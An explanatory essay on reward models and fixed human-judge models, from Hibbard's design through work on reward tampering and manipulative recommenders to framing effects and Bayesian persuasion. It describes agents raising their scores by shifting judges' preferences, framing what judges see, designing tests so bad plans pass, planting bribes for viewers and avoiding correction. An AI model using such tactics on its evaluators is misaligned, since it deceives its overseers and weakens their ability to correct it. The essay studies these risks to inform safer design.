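# Why accurate models of people can be manipulated as the people can

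## What does it mean to judge an agent by a fixed model of a person?

A fixed human model is a computer model of a person's judgements that developers build before an AI system starts to act, and that the system cannot alter afterwards. It stands in for a live human judge. When a live person judges a system, the easiest way for the system to get better marks may be to manipulate that person through flattery, pressure or worse. A system judged by a fixed model, at first sight, seems to have nobody to manipulate. Bill Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) set out an early and unusually explicit version of the idea. Related methods now help to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

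### Agents and the people who score them

An agent in this field is an AI system that chooses actions to score well with a judge. The judge can be a live person, a simulated person or a learned scoring model.

The mathematics is short. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and the list of all actions and observations so far is the history, h. A utility function u gives every history a number between 0 and 1. The agent also has a model of its surroundings, which supplies the probability ρ of each observation o after each action a. From these it computes the value of a history, v(h), and the value of taking an action after that history, v(ha):

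v(h) = u(h) + γ · max over a of v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ over o of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later utility count for less than earlier utility. The agent's only rule is to take the action with the highest v(ha), so if it lies, hoards or flatters, it does so because that makes the sum higher.

The rules of chess can supply a chess program's scores, but most of what people want from a machine has no such rules, and people are poor at writing them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) recounts an experiment in which men chose which of two photographs of women's faces they preferred. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph, and many of the men went on to explain why they had preferred it. So designers often ask people to judge results instead. They turn a person's approval into a number, the reward, and train the agent toward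 whatever earns more of it, a method called reinforcement learning.

An old weakness of this arrangement is that the person who gives the reward is part of the world that the agent acts on. An agent can earn more by producing results that the person likes, or by changing the person until they like the results, and the equations above treat the two alike. In the 2003 technical report *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might raise their rewards by "psychologically manipulating" or threatening their human teachers. Hibbard's book gives a cruder example, in which a machine rewarded for helping a person performs brain surgery on them so that the reward continues whether it helps or not.

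Hibbard had made the mistake himself in 2001, when he proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language and take it as their reward. By 2008 the target had become "long-term life satisfaction". In a September note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that an AI with this goal would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, and named the new paper as the replacement.

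### A learner and an actor

The new paper starts with a circular problem: a machine needs great learning ability to learn human values from observation, but it isn't safe to let a machine with that ability act until it knows those values. Hibbard avoids this circularity by dividing the work between two systems, one that only learns and one that acts.

The learner, which he labels π6, watches the world for a period that its designers set and then reports a single program that models what it saw, people included. Out of all candidate programs q it selects the one that maximises

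P(h0 | q) · ρ(q), with ρ(q) = 4^(−|q|)

Here h0 is the recorded history, P(h0 | q) is the probability that program q would have produced the observations in h0, and |q| is the program's length in bits. The second factor gives shorter programs more weight.

A good model has to capture how people respond to an agent's actions, but safety requires that the learner, π6, not act. Hibbard therefore has many human-level "surrogate" agents act and talk with people while π6 observes. In the book, each surrogate talks to only one person and never to other surrogates, so none of them develops a model of society as a whole. Hibbard proves, for the learner but not the surrogates, that it will report its model accurately and take no unintended actions. The history is complete before the computation begins, so no report can improve it, and the learner makes no predictions about the effects of its report.

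The actor, πm, takes over with the finished model. To weigh a possible future, it needs to know what each person on a list, D0, would make of it. Write z' for one run of the model up to that future, d for a person, h_d(z') for what happens to d in that run, and u_d(z') for d's values as they stand at the end of it. In the first version of the formula πm simply asks the modelled person, in ordinary language, to rate recent experience from 0 to 1. The model is probabilistic and may answer in several ways, so the formula averages over the possible continuations z'', each with its answer w(z''):

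u_d(z')(h_d(z')) = Σ P(z'' | z') · w(z'') / Σ P(z'' | z')

This means people don't have to write down their values. The modelled person only has to judge one concrete history at a time, and πm can present an enormous number of histories for judgment.

Hibbard then finds the old problem in a new place, because the modelled person who answers is the person at the end of the future under evaluation, after πm has acted on the world and on everyone in it. A future in which πm has altered people's values to suit itself will therefore score well. According to Hibbard, πm would have a motive to modify each person's utility function "so that they can be more easily maximized".

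The repair replaces u_d(z')(h_d(z')) with u_d(z0)(h_d(z')), where z0 is a run of the model that stops when πm takes over. The events still come from z', but the values now come from z0.

For example, suppose πm could build a good hospital, which the person would rate at 0.7 both before and after living through that future. Or πm could build nothing and drug the person into contentment. The drugged person would rate this future at 0.95, but the person as modelled at the start would rate it at 0.1. Under the first formula πm prefers the drug, by 0.95 to 0.7. Under the second it prefers the hospital, by 0.7 to 0.1. Hibbard wanted to block what we can call the preference-shift channel, where the agent raises its score by changing what the judge wants or believes before the judging.

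He protects the list of judges in a similar way. D0 contains the people alive when πm takes over, so πm gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. The book adds that a person whom the model predicts to be dead scores zero, because leaving the dead out of the average could give the agent a reason to get rid of dissatisfied people.

### How the modelled person sees the future

Under this repair, the person at z0 has not lived through z' and cannot report on it from memory, so something has to show it to them. Hibbard solves this by connecting two copies of the model, one at z0 with the person in it and one at the end of z'.

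The connection works as a loop, which Hibbard describes more fully in the book. The agent sends the modelled person a request to rate the future. The person explores an interactive rendering, in images and sound, of a short interval at the end of z'. The agent reads the person's responses as controls, uses them to select the next views, and sends those back. The loop ends when the person gives a number from 0 to 1, within a reasonable time limit. The estimate has the same form as before:

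u_d(z0)(h_d(z')) = Σ P(z'' | z0) · w(z'') / Σ P(z'' | z0)

The continuations z'' now start from z0 and contain the request, the exploration and the answer.

The rest of the formula averages over the runs z0 that fit the recorded history. It then applies a function f to each person's result and takes the mean over D0. Because f rises more and more slowly, a gain for a dissatisfied person counts for more than an equal gain for a contented one. The utility that πm maximises is the average of these means over z', weighted by the probability of each z'.

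The display matters most here because the modelled person scores a rendering of the future and, apart from what they already know, has nothing else to go on. In the 2012 paper, Hibbard says only that "visualization logic" connects the two copies of the model. In the book, Hibbard says that the acting agent, whose score depends on the person's answer, supplies that logic.

### The limits Hibbard admits

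Hibbard does not prove that πm avoids all unintended behaviour, and he acknowledges two faults in the display formula. The modelled person visualises a life without living it, and human values do not meet the conditions that a utility function requires. He argues that the modelled people will still judge the worst cases correctly. Every sane person, he says, gives human extinction a nearly minimal score, so the agent cannot gain by causing it, and the same goes for actions that a large majority abhors. This seems plausible, but it assumes that a catastrophe looks like one in the display.

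Hibbard kept the display because he saw no other way to obtain the values. The alternative would be to extract them from the learned model without using its conversational and visual interface, and he writes that "we do not know how to do that". He also acknowledges that nobody could compute the equations exactly with the resources available in this universe, so any real system would have to approximate them.

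A fixed model of people also becomes outdated as their values change. Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to run the world by values that people had outgrown, so his acting agent learns a new model periodically, perhaps at every step, and rebuilds its utility function from it. The human model is then fixed only between updates, and each new model is learned from people whom the agent has already affected. He acknowledges that this carries risks, and that the existing proofs that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function do not apply to this design. Hibbard (2019) returned to the design seven years later in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, where he called the function f "a hack" and left open how present people would value futures in which their values have changed.

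In the 2012 paper, Hibbard calls the architecture "intrusive and manipulative" and adds that the same seems likely of any superhuman AI. In the book, he expects that such an agent would turn to subtle manipulation if people rated open manipulation poorly.

Hibbard's companion paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, proposes testing AI designs inside a simulation that human designers then view. He notes that a tested agent might plant a written or spoken bribe in the simulated world, offering to act on the viewers' behalf in the real one. His safeguard is to finish the simulation before anyone looks and to give the agent no utility after it ends, so a viewer who takes the bribe is too late to help the agent. He does not regard the matter as completely resolved. The safeguard does not carry over to πm, because there the viewer's verdict is the score.

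### Present-day relatives

Current systems use much simpler models of human judgement. The most common is the reward model, a network that developers train on human ratings to predict how people would rate an output, and then use to train an agent. Older reward models return a single score, while newer ones write out an assessment first. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected about 109,000 pairs of answers with labels for the preferred one, and trained a reward model that draws up its own criteria, compares two answers on each criterion and then names the better. During this training, a smaller network checked the model's verdict on each criterion, and the team froze that network so that the two could not adapt to each other. They then used the reward model's verdicts to help train another language model.

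Developers also use general language models as judges by instructing them to compare answers. A prompt in *P-GenRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for individual users, asks the model to explain the user's preference briefly and give the number of the better response. This is closer to Hibbard's one model per person. Simulated people, which are language models that respond as a given person or kind of person would, are closer still. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes models that learn to write like particular users of Reddit and of chatbots. In one test, 360 people saw a user's history and two replies, one real and one from a model, and judged which the user had written. When a language model did the scoring, the version trained with a reward for passing as human scored highest in both settings. These scores measure how human a simulated user sounds, not what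 would change its mind.

These systems don't rate whole future worlds, and most of them model the average rater, not a specific person. But like Hibbard's design, they use a model of human judgement to score what an agent produces.

A better model of a person would match the person's verdicts more closely, including on inputs the person judges badly. Hibbard's substitution keeps such a model's starting values fixed, but it does not settle what the agent can gain by choosing what the model is shown and how it is framed. This leaves open whether scoring by a fixed model ends manipulation or moves it from the person's values to the person's view of the outcome.

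## What kind of manipulation does a fixed model remove?

Two things go into any verdict on what an agent has done. One is the judge's state of mind when the judging starts, which covers preferences, beliefs and mood. The other is what the judge sees. Write θ (theta) for the state of mind, x for what the judge sees, and J for the function that turns the pair into a score. The agent's action a can affect both, so the verdict on it is

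V(a) = J(θ(a), x(a))

An agent can try to raise V through either term. It can use the preference-shift channel, flattering or frightening the judge for weeks until they like what it produces. Or it can use the presentation channel, leaving the judge's state of mind alone and choosing which facts they see, in what order and in which words.

A fixed human model holds the state of mind at a starting value, θ0:

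V(a) = J(θ0, x(a))

The first term no longer depends on the agent's action. The agent can still flatter the living person, but that person no longer does the scoring, so flattery doesn't raise the agent's score. Hibbard's fix has this form, since it takes each person's values from the moment before the agent starts to act.

Seeing something changes what a person believes, so θ and x need to be separated carefully. Here θ is the judge's state when the judging begins, and x is everything that happens during it. When Hibbard's modelled person explores a rendering of the future before giving it a number, the whole exploration belongs to x. Actions outside the judging also change beliefs, often innocently. A LessWrong post, *An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate our beliefs*, gives the example of an agent that changes what a person thinks is in the next room by opening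 or closing a door. If that person scores the agent afterwards, the agent may have a reason to tamper with the belief. It would have no such reason if the judge were fixed before the door moved.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent's task, has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a single reward function that scores each step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends this model to people who change. Its dynamic-reward version adds a set of possible states of mind, each with its own reward function, and lets the agent's actions move the person from one state to another. Different versions of the same person can then score the same step differently. The mathematics doesn't determine which version should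 count, so the designer has to choose.

In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state if the system does nothing. Bob scores exposure at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once converted.

Suppose the system pushes at every one of H steps, and Bob scores each step as he is at that moment. The first push meets natural Bob and costs 100. The other H−1 pushes meet converted Bob and earn 100 each:

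−100 + 100(H−1) = 100(H−2)

If Bob as he was at the start scores every step instead, he gives each push −100, whatever has happened to him since, and the total is −100H.

The alternative is to leave him alone. The last column below assumes that doing nothing earns 10 a step from the unaffected person, as in a companion example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically indistinguishable from Bob's. If doing nothing earned 0, pushing would still come out ahead from the third step.

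| Steps (H) | Always push, scored by Bob as he then is | Always push, scored by Bob as he was at the start | Never push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 | 100 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead and is scored at each step by Bob's preferences at that time will convert him. Recommender systems that learn from clicks are similar, because users click after earlier recommendations have influenced them. The problem is worse when Bob's final preferences determine the score for every step. The system then scores higher by converting him even if there is only one step, because he rates that step after being converted. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people rate an answer after reading it.

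The result does not depend much on the numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for simple cases with two states of mind, no chance events and no way back once the person has changed. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, an agent that is scored in real time and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

That suggests making the agent short-sighted, which would work for Bob because pushing him doesn't improve the total score over one or two steps. But some influence raises the score immediately and does its damage later. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets a high score today but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations afterwards. A system serves the clickbait if it plans one step ahead, but not if it plans further. Planning further ahead can therefore remove one reason to influence people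 and create another, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the planning length isn't guaranteed to remove them all. Scoring by the natural Bob avoids the problem in his case, because the total for pushing only gets worse as H grows.

One might object that converted Bob is happy, that nobody is entitled to overrule him, and that converting him really is best if the scores are right. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes scores from different versions of a person sit on one scale, so that 100 points from converted Bob can offset 100 points lost by natural Bob. They also construct a case in which the assumption looks hard to defend. In the person's original state of mind, doing nothing earns 5 and influence earns 0. In the altered state, doing nothing earns 25 and influence earns 20. Both versions would rather the agent left them alone. Yet over ten steps, influencing the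 person until the last step and then stopping totals 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, against 50 for never interfering. The agent goes against what both versions prefer because the altered person scores both actions higher. If it used either version's scores throughout, it would do nothing.

### Scoring by what the person would have wanted

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines how general this protection is, using diagrams in which arrows stand for causes. It defines an agent as having an instrumental goal to bring about an event if the agent can cause the event and the event raises the reward the agent receives. Such a goal requires an unbroken chain of arrows from the agent's action, through the event, to the reward, but the chain doesn't guarantee that the goal exists.

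This makes a strong case for the fixed model. With θ fixed at θ0, the action can't change the score by changing the judge's state of mind. The argument doesn't depend on how clever the agent is, so the protection should not weaken as agents improve. One can't expect the same of a judge who has learned to watch out for flattery, or of a locked-down computer.

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks. It is corrected if the agent passes the user's square. Other squares flip the reward for rocks or for diamonds when the agent steps on them. An ordinary learning agent makes both rewards positive and then collects everything.

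An agent that scores future events by its present reward function gains nothing from flipping the squares for their own sake, but the design can fail in another way. One version of the agent takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever reward function is then in force, so it avoids the user, preserves the faulty function and gathers rocks. Another version plans as though its present function would govern all its later actions too. It neither avoids the user nor touches the squares, and it gathers diamonds as intended. So an agent that scores outcomes by a fixed function may have no reason to change that function to get higher scores, yet still have a reason to stop anyone from replacing it. This matters for any design that, like Hibbard's, updates its model of people from time to time.

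A counterfactual reward function is their more ambitious answer. The designers pick a harmless policy, π_safe, which nobody has optimised for anything. The agent learns how the user's corrections shape the reward function and predicts which function would have resulted if π_safe had been running all along. It then scores its real actions by that predicted function. In the notation above,

V(a) = J(θ_safe, x(a))

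where θ_safe is the state of mind the user would have reached without the agent's interference. In the grid, π_safe walks to the user and stays there. The agent works out that the user would then have corrected the function to reward diamonds, and gathers diamonds. Compared with θ0, the advantage is that θ_safe can move. If a person would have changed their mind anyway, the judge changes with them.

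The guarantee requires three assumptions. The reward function must not itself affect the world, for example by being visible to others who react to it. It must carry no information about how the world behaves. Each reward must depend on the state of the world, and not on later versions of the reward function. Under these assumptions, Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only possible instrumental goal concerning the reward function is to make it more informative about what it would have been under π_safe.

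This method still allows some unpleasant behaviour. In the paper's example, an agent that seeks information about someone's preferences might forcefully interrogate them. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under π_safe. For example, if the agent does something appalling and the user objects, the objection might have no effect, because under π_safe there would have been nothing to object to. The method also needs a good prediction of a history that never happened, which can take a lot of computation.

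Everitt and colleagues distinguish "tampering", which is interference with the reward process, from "gaming" a reward function, which their results don't cover. An agent games the function by finding a situation that the function scores too highly and going there, and rules against tampering don't prevent this. Everitt and colleagues say in closing that their design principles still leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

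They also discuss tampering with the reward function's input, which is closer to the x term. In a variant of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. One remedy, which they credit to Hibbard, is to reward the agent according to its beliefs about the world instead of the raw camera image. An agent that has stuck a picture on the lens knows it did so, and its beliefs about the diamonds don't change. But this works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise, they note, the agent may game it by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets. When the reward function is a faithful model of a person, the situations it scores too highly include the ones that would deceive the person.

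### Other ways of cutting the same link

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea beyond judges to parts of the world it calls "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what one wants for them and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating them. A person's political beliefs are one example. The paper proposes training the agent only on the effects it has on reward that do not pass through the delicate part. To do this, a simulation computes the reward with the delicate part set to the value it would have had under some default behaviour.

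In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still blocking the short way, so it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent does take the short way. It responds to where the person is, but has no reason to move them for its own benefit.

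The fixed human model is one case of the framework proposed by Farquhar and colleagues. The delicate part is the person's preferences, and the default is that they stay as they were. Farquhar and colleagues list the frozen preference model among the earlier proposals covered, together with the counterfactual reward function.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the approach on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who get good recommendations come back more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. The system earns a reward for each click. They compared ordinary training with three path-specific versions, one of which scored the systems by the users' initial preferences. All three slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time.

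In the simulation, however, the fixed judge removed the agent's incentive to change people but only some of the change itself. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because in this simulation exposure alone changes taste. An accurate recommender causes more, because it shows people the same topics repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only where the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it much harm. In their example of an unstable case, the content a user finds most interesting, given their present views, is also the content that would radicalise them. An agent scored by those views would radicalise the user despite having no incentive to do so.

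Decoupled approval, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the live judge but has them rate a different action from the one the agent carries out. Both actions are drawn independently from the same policy. If the action carried out corrupts the judge, the corrupted rating goes to the other action, so the corrupting action gains no particular benefit. Farquhar and colleagues treat the method as another member of their family of methods, with the agent's own policy as the default. It has the advantage of needing no model of the person. But the corruption may still leave the judge worse off, and the method does not address how the rated action is described to them.

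Penalties on induced preference shift come from work on recommender systems. Carroll published a paper on them in 2022 with Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Their method uses records of users' behavior to estimate how a given recommender would change people's preferences, and compares this with the natural course those preferences would have taken without it. In simulated experiments, they trained recommenders to keep preferences near that course. This limits change directly, including change that nobody aimed at, whereas the fixed judge addresses only the incentive to cause it. But somebody has to decide what the natural course is, and for a person who has used recommender systems every day for ten years, it isn't obvious that there is one.

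### The price of a fixed judge

Bob's example turned out well because most people would trust the state he started in. Suppose he had been a conspiracy theorist when the developers built the model. The fixed judge would then score each push at +100, and the best policy would be to push at every step. If Bob later stopped believing the theories and no longer wanted the material, the system would try to convert him back, against his present wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their more everyday example is a therapy chatbot trained on a personal reward model of a user named Charlie. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers collected his ratings, the chatbot would likely encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later.

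The same problem arises with the clickbait readers. A user who has not yet been disappointed rates clickbait above news. If that user is the permanent judge, the best policy is clickbait at every planning length, because the score never reflects the disillusionment that follows. A live judge's ratings would eventually have reflected it.

Fixing the judge also doesn't always keep the agent from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man named Derek whose main ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and score it at −10 a step. The original Derek approves of the plan at every step, so an agent with him as its judge makes him a poet and keeps him one. This changes his preferences and leaves him worse off by his own later account. The agent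 changes him because that is part of what the original Derek asked for, not to get better scores from the altered Derek, whose scores don't count.

Whether that is manipulation is debatable. People do choose careers that change them, and some are glad a friend pushed them. But it is an odd result for a method meant to keep agents from meddling with what people want.

Carroll and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to tell from the model which version of a person to trust. They pair Bob's example with one about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. Diana wants the nudges when she is energised but not when she is tired. The states, actions and scores have the same structure as Bob's, yet many people would side with natural Bob over the converted one and with energised Diana over the tired one. Always judging by the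 person's initial preferences would therefore protect Bob but leave Diana on the couch.

They compare eight rules for deciding whose verdict counts, including the ones above. Apart from a rule that has the designers pick the trusted self by hand, only two leave both Bob and Derek alone. One forbids the agent to change how the person's preferences would have developed without it. The other allows it to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction. Both are so cautious that they recommend doing nothing in most of the examples. That is reasonable when the alternative is showing someone a conspiracy video, but it is a poor policy for a teacher or a therapist, whose job is to change people.

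The longer the judge stays fixed, the more legitimate changes of mind it can miss. For a chatbot that answers a question in a few minutes, θ0 is the person who asked, and such changes will be rare and mostly small. A system that manages somebody's health or money for twenty years could miss many more, and larger ones. Hibbard chose the obvious remedy, periodic updating, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it may not undo lock-in, because converted Bob, asked again, will say that he wants more of the same.

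## Why does a faithful model stay open to persuasion?

A faithful model of a person gives the verdict that the person would give to the same input, including inputs on which the person judges badly. Developers who replace a live judge with a model usually want it to be as faithful as they can make it. The argument that an agent can still win over such a model has four steps:

1. Some presentations win a person's approval for a bad outcome.
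2. A faithful model gives the person's verdict on those presentations too.
3. The agent influences which presentation the model receives.
4. So the agent can win the model's approval for a bad outcome.

In the formula V(a) = J(θ0, x(a)), fixing the judge's starting state at θ0 does not fix x(a), what the judge sees. In the hospital and drug example, the modelled person initially rated the drugged future at 0.1 and the hospital at 0.7, but that assumed they saw the drugging. If the display shows a contented face and leaves out the syringe, the same person would rate what they saw at 0.8. The agent then scores higher with the drug than with the hospital, although nobody's values changed before the judging.

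Here an outcome is bad by the person's own standard if they would reject it for an available alternative after seeing both plainly and knowing the relevant facts. Without such a standard, calling an outcome bad in the first step would mean only that some observer disagrees with the judge. The conclusion is only that the agent can win approval by presenting a bad outcome well. It has a reason to do so only when that outcome, well presented, scores higher than the best honest alternative.

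### Approval that depends on the wording

A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts in different words changes a person's judgment. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the students, 72% chose A.

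Another 155 students read the same story with the programmes described differently. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C. But C is the same programme as A, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and D is the same as B.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by how people value gains and losses. Each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, and each further death adds a little less pain. A square-root curve has this property, though they don't use it themselves. On that curve, saving 200 people is worth √200, about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, about 8.2, so the sure programme has the higher value. Counted in deaths, the sure loss of 400 is worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing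 600 is worth about −16.3, so the gamble has the higher value. Their full theory also adjusts the probabilities and gives losses more weight than equal gains, but the curve is enough to produce the reversal.

A faithful model of these students has to approve the sure programme 72% of the time when the wording describes lives saved and 22% of the time when it describes deaths, choosing the gamble otherwise. Whoever picks the wording therefore picks the majority verdict. Different students answered the two versions, so the figures don't show any single person reversing. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50 in every 100 people would have switched from the sure programme to the gamble had they read about deaths instead of lives saved, and individual models of those people would have to switch too. Choosing better educated judges may not help much, because Tversky and Kahneman saw the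 same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

One could object that the disease problem shows that an agent can control the verdict, but not that this control does harm. The two programmes have the same expected number of deaths, and a sensible person could choose either.

Another problem in the same paper comes closer to showing harm. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two decisions before making either. In the first, 84% chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Both of these choices were made by 73% of people, and they combine to give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whether the person wins or loses.

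When Tversky and Kahneman offered the combined bets to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair. So the popular pair is a bad outcome by the standard above, and most people approved it because they faced it as two separate choices. A modified version with real payoffs gave a similar pattern. A faithful model would approve the popular pair too, and an agent that needs approval for a large plan can often choose whether to submit it whole or one part at a time.

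All of these descriptions are true, so a rule against lying would allow them all. Tversky and Kahneman also report an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about a vaccine that would cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when told it works in half of all cases than when told it works fully against one of two equally common strains.

### A judge who reasons perfectly

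Developers might try to solve the problem by modeling a better reasoner, someone who adds up bets correctly and whose choices don't depend on whether a report counts the living or the dead. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines what an interested party can do to influence such a person.

In their example, a criminal court judge wants only to reach the right verdict and values a just conviction and a just acquittal equally. The prosecutor wants only convictions. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed it and why.

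Without any evidence she acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely innocent than guilty. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that has two possible results, g (pointing to guilt) and i (pointing to innocence). Guilty defendants always produce g. Innocent defendants produce g with probability q, which he chooses. When the judge sees g, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her

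P(guilty | g) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

The judge convicts if the probability of guilt given g is at least 0.5, since Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles a tie in the prosecutor's favour. This requires 0.7q to be at most 0.3, so q can be at most 3/7. The share of cases with result g is 0.3 + 0.7q, which rises with q, so the prosecutor sets q at 3/7. Then g appears in 0.3 + 0.3 = 60% of cases, and the judge convicts in all of them.

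| Out of 100 defendants | No evidence | Prosecutor's investigation | Full truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Innocent but convicted | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Guilty but acquitted | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 70 | 100 |

The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the prosecutor's evidence. The investigation raises convictions from 0 to 60 per 100 defendants without making her more accurate, although she reasons correctly and the prosecutor tells no lies. She begins every case with the same preferences and the same belief that the chance of guilt is 0.3, and only the evidence she sees changes her decision. A fixed, perfectly faithful model of her, shown the same evidence, would therefore also convict 60 people, 30 of them innocent.

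The same arithmetic applies to an agent that designs the tests of its own work. Suppose 30% of its plans are good and its judge approves any plan that is at least as likely to be good as bad. If the agent designs tests that all the good plans and three in seven of the bad ones pass, the judge would approve 60% of its plans, and half of those would be bad.

Sound reasoning does limit how often the prosecutor can win a conviction. The judge's average belief across the possible results must equal the belief she started with, and here it does: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A judge who starts at probability p and convicts only at probability t or above will therefore convict in at most p/t of cases, as long as p is below t. If she demanded 90% certainty, the prosecutor could win convictions in at most 0.3/0.9 of cases, or about 33 in 100, and only about 3 of those people would be innocent.

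Caution therefore reduces the harm from persuasion but does not prevent it. Robertson modelled a judge who weighs the loss from a wrongful conviction more heavily than the gain from a just verdict, and showed that the prosecutor benefits from persuasion even when her loss aversion is extreme. But the prosecutor fails if he underestimates that aversion. If he designs the investigation to make her 90% certain and she needs 95%, she never convicts. A fixed model is a convenient target because its threshold does not change while the agent searches for it.

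The prosecutor also needs the judge to trust the way he produced his evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* assumes that he commits to an investigation and reports whatever it finds. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) explains that without this commitment, the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. So a judge who ignores the agent's unsupported claims is safe from this kind of persuasion, but also learns nothing from the agent. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is common enough in practice, and mention drug makers who must register a trial's design before they collect data. Developers may supply the commitment themselves when they fix a test procedure and let the agent decide what goes through it.

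### Real people and live persuaders

The ideal judge's average belief cannot move, because she knows how the prosecutor chose the evidence and discounts it. People in experiments do not seem to discount so thoroughly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. On average, belief rose substantially when the model argued for the theory and fell substantially when it argued against it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants also rated the model as more informative and more collaborative when it promoted the theory.

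These ratings are a problem for any design that relies on judges to notice manipulation. People who had just moved toward a false belief tended to rate the source favorably, and a model trained on ratings like these would learn to do the same.

Costello and colleagues also found grounds for optimism. Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy than when it promoted one, and later corrections reversed the effect of promoting one. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. That instruction restricts the persuader but leaves the judge as persuadable as before. It also wouldn't stop the prosecutor, who already reports every result accurately.

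Warning the judge may not help much either. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracies, some participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by about 9 points, and the warning did not detectably weaken the effect. Similarly, the judge in the courtroom knows the prosecutor's aim and convicts anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the AI was arguing for the truth, and a warning might do more against a persuader who is wrong. In another version, the AI was not told to persuade, only to supply relevant facts and counterarguments, and belief fell by about 12 points. If facts account for most of the effect, a persuader can achieve much of it by choosing which facts to present.

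### Who chooses the presentation?

The third step, that the agent influences what the model receives, is hard to deny in today's systems. A chatbot writes the answer being judged, including how it is presented. In Hibbard's design, the acting agent supplies the display.

Designers could give control of the display to a separate program, but the agent would still influence what it shows through its actions in the world. For example, a cleaning robot judged on photographs of the floor can earn good marks by putting the rubbish in a cupboard, even if every photograph is accurate and nobody has touched the camera.

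Everitt and colleagues define tampering with a reward function's input as changing the relationship between the facts that matter and what the function observes, beyond the range the designers intended. The picture taped to the camera lens clearly falls outside that range, but the intended range for wording is much less clear. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are both accurate reports of the same programme, so a designer who allows accurate reports has allowed both.

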